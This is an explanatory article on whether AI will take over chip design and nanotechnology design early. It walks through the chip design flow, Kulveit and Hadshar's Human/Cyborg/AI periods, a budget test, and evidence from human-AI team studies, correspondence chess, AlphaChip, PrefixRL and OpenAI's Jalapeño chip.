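# Whether AI will take over chip design and nanotechnology design before other kinds of engineering

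## The question, and how chips and nanoscale objects are designed

Chip design means turning a description of what an electronic circuit should do into a drawing that a factory can print in silicon. Nanotechnology design is a looser term for planning objects whose parts measure roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). People in both fields work mostly on computers, and since the early 2020s AI systems have done a growing share of that work. It is an open question whether AI will eventually do all of it, and whether that will happen sooner than in civil, mechanical or chemical engineering.

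In 2023 Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar published *Cyborg Periods*, a blog post from the AI alignment research group ACS. They argued that AI will overtake people at different times in different fields, and that each field can pass through three stages. In the Human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the Cyborg period, teams of people and AI outperform either alone. In the AI period, AI outperforms people, and adding people doesn't help or does harm. Kulveit and Hadshar think chess, go and shogi have already reached this last stage.

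Kulveit and Hadshar list chip design and "some kinds of physical engineering/manufacture/nanotech/design" among the fields that "could end up mattering a lot". They chose the fields because better capabilities there could greatly increase the power of whoever, or whatever, has them, not because of timing. They did not predict that chips or nanotechnology would come first or place either field in one of the three periods, and they doubted that anyone could forecast the order. The claim that AI will take over these fields early therefore needs a separate argument. They also warned that a whole field may be too coarse a unit, since its parts can advance at different speeds. Chip design is a good example because it is a series of quite different jobs.

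### From a specification to a finished chip

*LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) describes chip design as staged refinement, in which each stage takes a description of the circuit and returns a more detailed one with the same meaning. Engineers do this with electronic design automation (EDA) software. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional division of labour, in which engineers write the constraints, launch the tools, read the reports and revise the design, while the tools do the computing. A tiny circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers can illustrate most of this process.

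Chip design begins with a specification. People write it as text documents, slides and design notes, based on customers' needs and the budget. One sentence would be enough to specify the adder. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) tested their start-up Verkor's AI system with a 219-word specification for a small processor. The specification set out the instruction set, a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz and a maximum of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Commercial specifications are far longer.

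Architects then decide how many computing units the chip will have, how much memory it will have and where, and how data will travel between them. They pass on block diagrams and descriptions of the interfaces. People still do most of this work. *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, Tom's Hardware's overview of industry practice in 2026, reports that engineers define architectures and make the fundamental decisions even at companies that use AI heavily in later stages of design. Verkor's system is a partial exception. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that a later version of it worked out the architecture of a small accelerator (a chip built for one class of computation, here running language models), though its instructions already suggested where the block should sit and what it should compute.

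Next, engineers write the architecture as register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in a language called Verilog. RTL specifies what each storage element in the circuit will hold after the next clock tick. The adder takes one line, roughly "at each tick, set sum to a plus b". Some teams write at a higher level and use software to generate the RTL. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (2025) describes a method that starts from C or C++ programs. OpenAI's engineers used a comparable open-source tool, XLS, for parts of the company's first chip, Jalapeño, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). Language models suit this step because RTL is text that looks much like software. OpenAI reports that its models have rewritten RTL for Jalapeño and for AMD processors, and that AMD has sent some of the changes for manufacture.

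In verification, engineers check the RTL against the specification, report bugs and eventually judge whether the design is safe to build. Simulators run the RTL on test inputs, and a test program compares the results with a trusted reference. Other software tries to prove that a stated property always holds. Testing every input is impractical even for the adder, which has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A machine that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years. Engineers therefore have to choose which cases to run and which properties to prove.

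An early version of Verkor's first processor had a typical bug. When a program jumps to another address, the processor must discard the instruction it has already fetched from just after the jump. This version ran that instruction instead, and a test revealed the error when the third register write did not match the reference simulator's. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) treats verification as part of every design stage, since a fault found at any stage can send the design back to an earlier one. Engineers direct most of this work but increasingly hand parts of it to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools. Liu and colleagues list products from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, three large EDA vendors, in which agents write tests and help with debugging, though the descriptions come from the vendors themselves.

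Logic synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The software also needs a library of the gates that the chosen factory can make and a file of timing limits. A plain 32-bit adder becomes 32 one-bit adders of about five gates each. If the clock is too fast for the carry to ripple through all 32, the software uses a larger arrangement that computes carries in parallel but takes more area and power. Designers trade off power, performance and area (PPA) in this way until the layout is finished. Synthesis has been largely automatic for decades, and engineers control it through constraints and settings.

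Physical design gives every gate a position and every connection a wire. Floorplanning decides where the large blocks go, and placement does the same for individual gates. Clock-tree synthesis then builds the branching network that delivers the clock signal everywhere at nearly the same moment, and routing draws the remaining wires. The process turns a netlist into a layout and produces reports on the layout's quality. Liu and colleagues point out that an out-of-date timing file alone can spoil the result. Specialist engineers do this work with EDA software, and Google also uses AlphaChip, a program that learned floorplanning by trial and reward. Companies often bring in outside help. Infobae reports that Broadcom, an established chip company, worked mainly on the physical design and manufacture of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026)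 describes its contribution more vaguely, as knowledge of connectivity and other areas.

Before release, engineers put the layout through final checks, known as sign-off. Software tools test whether signals arrive in time, whether neighbouring wires disturb each other, whether the shapes obey the factory's rules and whether the layout still matches the circuit. The result is a pass or a list of violations. AI companies still rely on conventional software for these checks. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that his team used the standard tools for sign-off because "there's no real alternative today".

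At tape-out, the design team sends the layout to the factory in a file format called GDSII. The factory or a supplier uses the file to make a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints the pattern onto silicon. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a mask set for a 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million, so a mistake found after tape-out is expensive. Companies sometimes make a second attempt anyway, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño. The revised version reportedly delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the original. Tom's Hardware suspects the original had design oversights, but doesn't know whether people or AI made them.

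A separate company usually manufactures the chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The factory uses masks to turn blank silicon discs, called wafers, into wafers covered with chips. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* reports an estimate from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) that processing a 2-nanometre wafer would cost about $30,000, up from about $20,000 for the previous generation. Designing a chip faster doesn't shorten the months its wafer spends on the production line.

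### What a chip project costs and how long it takes

Verkor's two papers put the usual cost of developing a leading-edge chip at more than $400 million and the usual time at 18 to 36 months, with a team of hundreds. Krishna and colleagues call these figures widely understood but cite no source, and their company builds a product meant to reduce them, so the figures need an independent check.

Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* concludes that published estimates of design cost are the right order of magnitude for leading-edge chips, but run high because they assume a design that starts from scratch, which no real project does. Many of those estimates come from IBS, and they vary widely. IBS put the cost of a 16/14-nanometre chip at about $310 million in 2014 and $106 million in 2018. For a 5-nanometre chip, its 2018 estimate was $542.2 million, while Semiconductor Engineering's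 *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond* quotes IBS at $436.3 million. If the 5-nanometre cost followed the earlier pattern of decline, it would fall to around $280 million.

IBS estimates that a large 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million to design, including about $314 million for software, according to Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. At the low end, SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* reports that several start-ups made 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million, software included. Verkor's figure of $400 million is therefore believable for a large company's flagship chip, but several times too high for a start-up that licenses most of its building blocks and avoids the newest process.

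The sources agree better on how long chip design takes. Marc Swinnen of the simulation-software company Ansys told Semiconductor Engineering that a new Apple chip takes 18 months and hundreds of designers. Ho gives 18 months to two years as the old norm, and HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out. HotHardware compares that figure with Jalapeño's nine months, but the comparison favors Jalapeño because its nine months run only from the first RTL code to tape-out. Infobae reports that OpenAI needed a little under 20 months to get from the first architecture to the first chip. That is still fast for a team that averaged fewer than 100 people and started without any earlier code, but it is within Verkor's usual range, and Ho says the team avoided difficult features such as stacking chips in three dimensions.

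### What "nanotechnology design" can mean

Chips are themselves nanoscale objects, although "3-nanometre" is now the name of a manufacturing generation and doesn't match any particular length on the chip. People usually use "nanotechnology" to mean something other than chips. Kulveit and Hadshar include "nanotech" in their list without elaborating, and the word could cover several kinds of work with little in common.

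One kind of nanoscale design uses biological molecules. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A designer picks a function, such as binding to one spot on a virus, and looks for a chain that will fold into a shape that performs it. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, so a chain of 100 has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130, which is far too many to try. DNA can also serve as a building material, because its bases pair by a simple rule. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, a designer takes one strand of about 7,000 bases and designs some 200 short strands that bind to it at chosen places and fold it into the intended shape. The pairing rule is so regular that ordinary software could do much of the routine work long before language models existed.

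Nanoscale optical devices are pieces of silicon, glass or metal that bend, split or filter light using details smaller than its wavelength, which is roughly 400 to 700 nanometres for visible light. Designers can use Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, to calculate how a given pattern will affect light. A program can therefore start from the desired behaviour and adjust the pattern until the simulated device behaves that way, which engineers call inverse design.

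Materials designers choose elements and an arrangement for their atoms, hoping to make a better battery, catalyst or magnet. They use quantum-mechanical calculations to estimate whether the arrangement would be stable and what properties it would have. Only the arrangement they design is nanoscale, and the product may be a slab as large as a door.

K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, most fully in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). He described gears, bearings and arms made of precisely placed atoms, which would follow a program to build other objects by positioning reactive molecules one at a time. Nobody has built such a system, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could, because fingers made of atoms would be too thick and too sticky to put single atoms where they were wanted.

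These fields differ most in what happens after a design is finished. A chip designer sends a file to an existing factory whose rules state in advance what it can make. The same sort of factory can make many optical devices. A protein designer orders DNA that encodes the chain, puts it into bacteria, and can often learn within weeks whether the protein folds and works. A predicted crystal has no such standard route, because a calculation can show that the material would be stable without showing which ingredients, temperatures and steps would produce it. No factory exists for Drexler's machines, and someone would have to build the first one by other means.

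A successful design is therefore weak evidence that the finished object will work as intended. In August 2026 the start-up Architect Labs claimed that AI had designed almost all of a chip called Redwood. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has manufactured the chip. The design runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to implement different circuits, and the claimed advantage over an Nvidia product is a projection. Architect Labs could at least pay a factory to make the chip and then test it. If a program produced a thousand designs for molecular gears, its users could simulate them but would have no way to build one and see whether it turns.

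## What it means for AI to have taken over a field

By Kulveit and Hadshar's definition, a field is in the AI period only when AI alone beats people alone and matches people working with AI. Architect Labs' claim that AI designed almost all of a chip, even if it were true, would not be enough to put chip design in that period. The second comparison is harder to make, because it requires putting together a good team of people and AI and then showing that the AI does as well without the people.

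### The budget test

In a comment on the 2023 post, reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *All of Tomáš Gavenčiak's Comments + Replies*, Tomáš Gavenčiak reframed these comparisons by asking how someone should spend $1,000 on a project to get the best possible result. In the Human period, they should spend all of it on people. In the Cyborg period, they should split it between people and AI, and still spend something on each even if the price of either changed about tenfold. In the AI period, they should spend all of it on AI, and moving a dollar to people would make the result worse.

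Let Q(h, a) be the expected quality of the result when h dollars go to people and a dollars go to AI, with h + a = 1,000. The field is in the AI period if Q(0, 1,000) is higher than Q(h, 1,000 − h) for every h above zero. If people are worth hiring at today's wages but not at double those wages, the field is in a grey zone that fits neither the Cyborg period nor the AI period.

To illustrate the test, suppose a company wants a small circuit that compresses images in a camera. An engineer costs $100 an hour and, given ten hours, delivers a working circuit 70% of the time. An AI system costs $100 per attempt, and a free, perfect checker identifies any attempt that works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of n attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

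At first p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 0.1%, so ten attempts have only about a 1% chance of success. Even one attempt would waste an hour of the engineer's time, and the project is in the Human period.

Some years later p has reached 5%, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds 40% of the time. But the engineer can now spend five hours clarifying the specification and breaking the job into parts, which raises p to 30%. The other $500 buys five attempts, and the chance of success is 83%. This is the Cyborg period, when she and the AI do better together than either could alone. Even if her rate rises to $1,000 an hour, so that $500 buys only half an hour of her time, she is still worth hiring if that half-hour raises p to 15%, because the team then succeeds 56% of the time, compared with 40% for the AI alone.

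Eventually the AI's chance of success on each attempt, p, reaches 30% without help, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds 97.2% of the time. An hour with the engineer costs $100, which now pays for one attempt. If her hour raises p to 31%, at least one of the nine remaining attempts succeeds 96.5% of the time, slightly less often than ten attempts without her. She would have to raise p to about 32.7% for her hour to be worth $100.

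The engineer in the last case still improves every attempt, and if she worked for free, the chance of success would rise to 97.6%. She loses her place because spending the same money on computing raises the chance of success more. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the AI misreads the specification in the same way every time, a tenth attempt adds nothing, and an engineer who notices the misreading is worth far more than $100.

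### Weaker claims that sound similar

AI can beat every engineer at one part of a job without moving the field into a new period. If a program arranges the blocks of a chip better than any person, the best plan is to use the program for that and pay people for the rest, so the budget is still split between AI and people.

AI can finish a job unaided before it has taken over a field. Several groups have built agents that turn a written specification into a chip layout, but their success doesn't show that a person would have had nothing to add. In the invented project, AI working alone delivered circuits 40% of the time in the middle of the Cyborg period, and adding an engineer roughly doubled that rate.

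AI may also be cheaper but worse. Suppose an AI system can design a circuit for $10, but the circuit uses twice as much power as one an engineer would design, and spending more on the AI doesn't help. Many customers would take the cheaper design, and engineers could lose a lot of work. But a customer who wanted the best design that $1,000 could buy would still hire an engineer, so the field would not be in the AI period.

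Hours worked are also a poor measure. An AI system might spend 500 hours on a design and an engineer only one, but the engineer's work could still determine whether the product works. Gavenčiak expects that the split may become very lopsided in some Cyborg-period work, and gives the computing budgets of leading AI labs as an example.

### Whether a person can make the result worse

Gavenčiak argues that adding a person can do harm, because the assumption that the AI can always ignore the person's advice holds only in an idealised case. If the advice is worse than the AI's own judgement 99.9% of the time, and nobody can tell which 0.1% to follow, listening to the person does more harm than good.

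Experiments on human-AI teams have found losses of this kind. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of such experiments under a plan they had registered in advance. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, teams did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the study, which covered 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, and reports that teams beat unaided people by 0.64. Where people were better than the AI, teams gained 0.46 over the person alone, and where the AI was better, they lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

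Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Removing outlying experiments shrank the shortfall to 0.20. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

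The losses are striking because the people in these experiments gave their advice for free, whereas the engineer in the invented project did harm by spending money. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a clear example in medicine. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Those doctors could have scored about 92% by copying the model's answers, so their result is evidence that they didn't know when to trust it. It doesn't show whether a better-organised team could have beaten the model. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, but this comparison was exploratory and can't establish the cause. Chip designers already divide their work into stages, so they may be better placed than the doctors. Vaccaro and colleagues began their search from reviews covering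 areas such as education, programming, creative work and medicine, which are quite different from a two-year chip project.

Most of this research also doesn't measure how well the AI performs alone, which is what matters here. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis did. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, warns that a person who does better with AI may still be doing worse than the AI would without them.

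### Correspondence chess

Chess is the standard example of a field that AI has taken over, though the evidence for this is less direct than its reputation suggests. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), teams of people and engines (chess-playing programs) outperformed both the best people and the best engines in open tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Engines have improved enormously since then, but people still compete in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and are allowed to use engines.

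One reader of *Cyborg Periods* therefore doubted that chess belonged in the AI period, and asked for clear evidence that people add nothing. Someone conceded in reply that a top player might still contribute something, but guessed that $1 million of extra computing would contribute more, and counted that as the AI period "for most practical purposes". The budget test uses the same reasoning.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, mostly supports the reply. His *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) describes older games that he won by finding moves the engines had missed. In one, the engines favoured a line that left White a pawn ahead in a drawn endgame, and Edwards found a different move that won. He writes that engines based on neural networks have since changed everything. He sees people's main hope in slow manoeuvring in blocked positions,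 where a plan may take more moves to work than an engine can calculate. He tried this in the championship final, taking 37 moves to get his opponent to advance one pawn, and the game was still a draw.

Almost all top-level correspondence games now end in draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) found only one ordinary win in 120 games of Edwards' final, after excluding a clerical error and one player's forfeits. In *Not all draws are the same* (2025), the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel says that around 98% of games in many tournaments are draws. As of August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th final, all of them draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026).

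Another reader of the 2023 post suggested that chess would properly enter the AI period once correspondence players quit out of boredom. They haven't quit, and Tani reports that entries for the preliminary round of the world championship rose by almost 23% in 2026. But people play chess for fun, so the number of entrants is weak evidence about whether players improve on their engines.

The draws are also weak evidence, because both sides in these games have a person and an engine. A fair test would match players with engines against engines alone, with equal computing power. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* proposed such a match, with 100 players against the three best engines, but nobody there reported holding one. *Modeling the Centaur* comes nearest, with a simulation that paired a program that imitates human players with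 a much stronger engine. It found that the pair could in principle play a good deal better than either alone, but that a chess expert could identify only a small fraction of the situations in which the weaker partner had the advantage.

Chess is probably in the AI period for practical purposes, but it is an awkward model for engineering. If good play always leads to a draw, neither an extra dollar of computing nor an extra dollar of human advice improves the result, so the budget test can't distinguish between them. Engineers rarely reach such a limit, since they can usually make a chip a little faster or more efficient.

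### Logic synthesis and routing

Chip designers already leave whole jobs to software, including choosing logic gates and drawing wires, which engineers once did by hand. Nobody with $1,000 to spend on designing a 32-bit adder would pay an engineer to pick its gates one by one. Under the budget test, these steps entered something like the AI period long ago, although the programs mostly use conventional algorithms and engineers still set the constraints.

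Chip design as a whole remained human work. Engineers used the time that automation saved them to design much larger chips, and moved on to writing RTL, planning architectures and checking the results. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes a similar shift in chess, where what people can usefully contribute can change as machines improve.

The share of automated tasks is a misleading measure because automation can lead to new tasks. Suppose engineers do ten tasks, software takes over six, and the bigger designs that follow create five new ones. Software has automated 60% of the original tasks, yet people still have nine to do. AI would have to take over the new work as well before the field entered the AI period.

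### Stating the goal and signing off

A fully automated design project would still need someone who wants the product. Gavenčiak points out that people's preferences and feedback would stay valuable in the AI period, and he is unsure whether to count such a project as AI or Cyborg.

Whether AI has taken over a field should depend on what people still contribute to the designs. Someone who asks for a hearing aid that lasts two days on one battery is a customer, not a designer, just as they would have been when people did all the designing. But a specification that fixes a processor's instruction set and clock rate, as Verkor's did, contains engineering decisions. If the AI system would have made worse decisions on its own, the project belongs in the Cyborg period, however short the specification was.

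A person who signs off on a design may be doing real design work or none. If the law requires a signature and the signer never improves anything, the field could be in the AI period even though it still employs people. But rare corrections can be very valuable. If 1% of an AI system's designs had a fault that ruined a $30 million mask set, the average loss would be $300,000 per design. A reviewer who caught a third of those faults would save an average of $100,000 per design. She would be worth hiring for less than that per design, unless she often rejected good designs or the same money bought better automatic checks.

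### Signs that a field has entered the AI period

- Researchers give the same design jobs and budget to people, to AI, and to people with AI, and AI alone at least matches the best team anyone can assemble.
- Companies stop paying engineers to work on their most valuable products, as well as on cheap ones where a worse design would do.
- Reviewers still examine AI designs, but their changes no longer improve the products that come out of the factory.
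- Customers describe what they need in everyday terms, and AI makes the technical choices that engineers now write into specifications.
- Engineers who lose tasks to AI don't find new design work in the same field.
- Companies don't bring engineers back when the price of computing rises several-fold.

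## AI that improves single parts of a chip

Since about 2020, engineers have led projects that use AI to improve individual parts of chips. They give a program one well-defined part of the design and a way to score the result, then decide whether to use what it produces. Google's work on floorplanning is the best-known and most disputed early example.

### AlphaChip

A large block of a chip can contain millions of small logic gates and hundreds of macros, which are mostly memories with a fixed shape. Engineers usually place the macros first, and software then fits the gates around them. A poor arrangement forces signals through long wires, which slows the chip and wastes power. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of ways to place 1,000 objects on a grid of 1,000 cells at more than 10^2,500.

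They treated placement as a one-player game and used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to choose those that lead to a higher reward. The program places macros one at a time, roughly from largest to smallest. Before each move, it receives the state, which consists of the list of connections, the positions of the macros already placed, and the macro to place next. The action is to choose a grid cell for that macro, and the program can choose only cells where the macro fits.

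The reward is zero until the last macro is in place. A quick conventional method then spreads the logic gates around the macros, and the program computes

R = −(W + λC + γD)

where W is the estimated length of the wires, C is how crowded they would be, D is how densely the gates are packed, and engineers choose the weights λ and γ. Suppose both weights are 0.5. A layout with W = 100, C = 40 and D = 20 gets a reward of −130. Another layout with shorter wires (W = 90) but more crowding (C = 70) gets −135, so the program learns to prefer the first. The reward is a stand-in for the chip's real speed and power, which conventional software would need hours to estimate for each layout.

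A program with no prior training has to learn floorplanning from scratch for every block. Mirhoseini and colleagues therefore pre-trained theirs on up to 20 blocks from TPUs, Google's AI accelerators, and then trained it further on the new block. They reported that it produced floorplans in under six hours, whereas human experts needed months, and that the results were comparable to or better than the experts' in power, performance and area. Google used the layouts in a TPU.

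Other researchers had trouble confirming this, because the TPU blocks were secret and Google had released only part of the code. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the missing parts and tested the method on public circuits. In most of their comparisons it lost to simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and keeps mostly those that help. Commercial software and human experts also generally did better. Cheng and colleagues found that the method's reward was only loosely related to the quality of the finished layout. They also found that Google's code took starting positions for the gates from a commercial tool, and that removing this information made the results worse.

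Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, went further in *The False Dawn* (2023), a critique that Communications of the ACM later published in revised form. He argued that the 2021 paper left out data and methods needed to reproduce it and avoided comparisons with the strongest alternatives. His employer sells competing software, which is a reason to check his claims but doesn't refute them. In September 2023, Nature's editors added a note to the 2021 paper warning that people had questioned its performance claims. The same month, Kahng retracted the favourable commentary he had written to accompany it.

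Nature removed the note a year later, when it published an addendum by the Google team. The addendum gave more detail on pre-training, released a pre-trained version of the program and introduced the name AlphaChip. In November 2024 Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean answered the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed*, objecting that Cheng and colleagues had skipped pre-training, used about a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics processors (GPUs), and stopped before training had finished. They also thought the test circuits, which used older manufacturing processes, were unlike modern chips.

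The pre-training objection is serious, because learning from earlier blocks was the main idea of the method. But the comparison that would settle the matter is still missing. It would require pre-training AlphaChip fully on modern blocks, giving the best commercial software and simulated annealing an equal budget, and letting outsiders check the finished layouts. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that Google had used AlphaChip in three generations of TPUs, and Tom's Hardware notes that Google has published little about its progress since then. Repeated use by a company with a lot of money at stake is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful. It is weaker evidence that AlphaChip beats the alternatives, and no evidence that it produces its layouts without help from Google's engineers.

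### Arithmetic circuits

Adders and multipliers are easier to judge than floorplans. A chip contains thousands of copies of them, each one is small enough for software to synthesise quickly, and arithmetic defines their correct outputs.

The fast version of the 32-bit adder computes its carries in parallel steps, which can be arranged in a great many ways. *PrefixRL* (Roy and colleagues at Nvidia, 2021) trained a program to add or remove one step at a time. After each change, ordinary synthesis software measured the adder's area and delay, and the program's reward was the improvement. Nvidia later reported that its best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than one from a leading commercial tool at the same speed, and that its H100 generation of processors contained nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way. Training for 64 bits took about 32,000 hours of GPU time. That would cost $64,000 at a rental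 price of $2 an hour, a large sum for one adder, though the cost per chip is very small if millions of chips use it.

Language models made it possible to edit the RTL itself. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025), a white paper on a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly asks language models to change a program and keeps the versions that score best, describes a small example. The system removed unnecessary bits from an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in a TPU. Engineers confirmed that the change was correct and included it in an upcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesis software independently found the same saving at a later design stage, so the edit mainly demonstrated what the system could do.

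### Jalapeño's circuits

OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, is the strongest example so far of AI improving parts of a manufactured chip. OpenAI says its engineers began using o3-mini, a small model by later standards, for this work in early 2025. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the method in a podcast that October, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. He said engineers would take components that people had already optimised and "just pour compute into it" until the model found further improvements.

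OpenAI describes similar work it later did with AMD, in which a model rewrites the RTL of a block, then uses Synopsys tools to check that the new version behaves the same and to measure its power, speed and area. In Jalapeño, the changes included sharing hardware between calculations and moving work from one clock cycle to another so that the circuit stored fewer intermediate results. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder also took up about 15% less area but still needed two cycles.

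In August 2026 OpenAI presented different figures at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processors. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists five gains over human designs. BF16, FP4 and FP32 are number formats that use 16, 4 and 32 bits.

| Part of the chip | What it does | Stated gain | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 multiplier | Multiplies two 16-bit numbers | 56% | "PPA", not specified further |
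| FP4 dot-product block | Multiplies pairs of 4-bit numbers and adds the results | 21% | "PPA", not specified further |
| FP32 accumulator | Keeps a running total in 32 bits | 10% | "PPA", not specified further |
| Matrix unit | Multiplies large tables of numbers | 10% | Area |
| SIMD (vector) unit | Applies one operation to many numbers at once | 8% | Area |

The largest number, the 56% improvement in a multiplier's PPA, is the hardest to interpret because PPA covers power, performance and area. A multiplier that is 56% smaller is a very different achievement from one that is 56% faster. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), written live during the talk, also describes the figure only as a PPA win over a human baseline. The figure may be a combined score. For example, a multiplier with 15% less area and half the latency would have an area times latency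 of 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 of the original, an improvement of 57.5%. That is close to 56%, but OpenAI hasn't said that its redesigned multiplier was the BF16 one, or that it used this kind of score.

Even the area figures vary. The conference figures were 10% for the matrix unit and 8% for the vector unit, while OpenAI's later account gives 10% and about 13%. The later figures count only standard cells, the logic gates that synthesis software picks from a library. The two vector-unit figures could both be right if the 8% also included memory and other parts that the models didn't change, but OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. It calls the later figures estimates by its own team.

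SemiAnalysis' *OpenAI Jalapeño: Better Than Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not make clear the manufacturing, voltage and temperature conditions behind the area figures. Engineers can often make a circuit smaller by letting it run slower, so a fair comparison holds speed and operating conditions fixed. OpenAI told SemiAnalysis that the AI-assisted blocks also improved on timing and power, which would mean they did not get smaller by running slower, but it gave no figures.

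OpenAI describes the optimisations as "silicon proven" because they worked in the finished chips. This is stronger evidence that the circuits are correct than Architect Labs has for Redwood. But it doesn't measure the savings, because nobody manufactured a second Jalapeño with the human-designed versions of the same circuits.

People could also have improved on the human baseline. Brockman said OpenAI's experts agreed that the improvements were possible but would have taken about a month to find by hand, according to Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas*. He said this ten months before the Hot Chips talk, so he may have meant different circuits. If his description also holds for the published figures, the AI was faster than people but didn't do anything they couldn't. A deadline can still prevent people from making such improvements, since no chip company gives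 every multiplier another month. The budget test depends on the price, though, and OpenAI hasn't published how much computing the searches used.

AMD's designs are a somewhat harder test because its engineers had been refining them for years. OpenAI reports PPA gains of up to 14% on parts of AMD's flagship GPU, which it says amounted to about a year's progress in less than five months. AMD verified single-digit percentage gains on key blocks of its next flagship processor. The 14% gain was the best result, and neither company has published the average or the number of failed attempts.

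Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that these gains apply only to parts of the chip. If the standard cells of the matrix units filled 30% of a chip and those of the vector units filled 10%, savings of 10% and 13% respectively would free 4.3% of the chip. A small saving is still useful, and it can matter a good deal where space is tight. OpenAI said at Hot Chips that AI-assisted optimisation had made some circuitry fit where it otherwise wouldn't have, but didn't say which circuitry.

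### Where Jalapeño's performance comes from

Jalapeño's overall gains are much larger than its smaller arithmetic circuits could explain. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, on three openly available language models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, with delays 1.7 to 3.6 times shorter.

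The numbers came from OpenAI. SemiAnalysis watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory but didn't run its own full set of tests. It considers Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison because Rubin uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Compared with Nvidia's published Rubin results, Jalapeño still did more work per unit of power, but about the same amount per dollar.

OpenAI attributes the advantage mainly to moving less data. Jalapeño has 64 core slices, each paired with its own slice of memory, and a separate fast network for the exchanges that language models need most often. TechInsights places Jalapeño's matrix engine in the same broad family as Google's TPU, a family of designs that keep a model's parameters in place while the input streams past them. People chose this architecture. OpenAI has never claimed that AI invented it, and Tom's Hardware concludes that the engineers remained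 responsible for it.

AI had a larger measurable effect on the software that runs on the chip. After the first chips arrived, engineers used internal models to improve a routine for attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others. Infobae reports that the routine went from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours. The starting point was clearly very poor, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI also reports that AI-written versions of selected routines ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. As with the arithmetic circuits, the task was precise and the results could be measured, in this case by running the code on the chip.

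### How long Jalapeño took

When OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño in June, it said the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was the fastest development ever for a high-performance chip of this kind. SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months, starting from when hiring for the team began in mid-2024.

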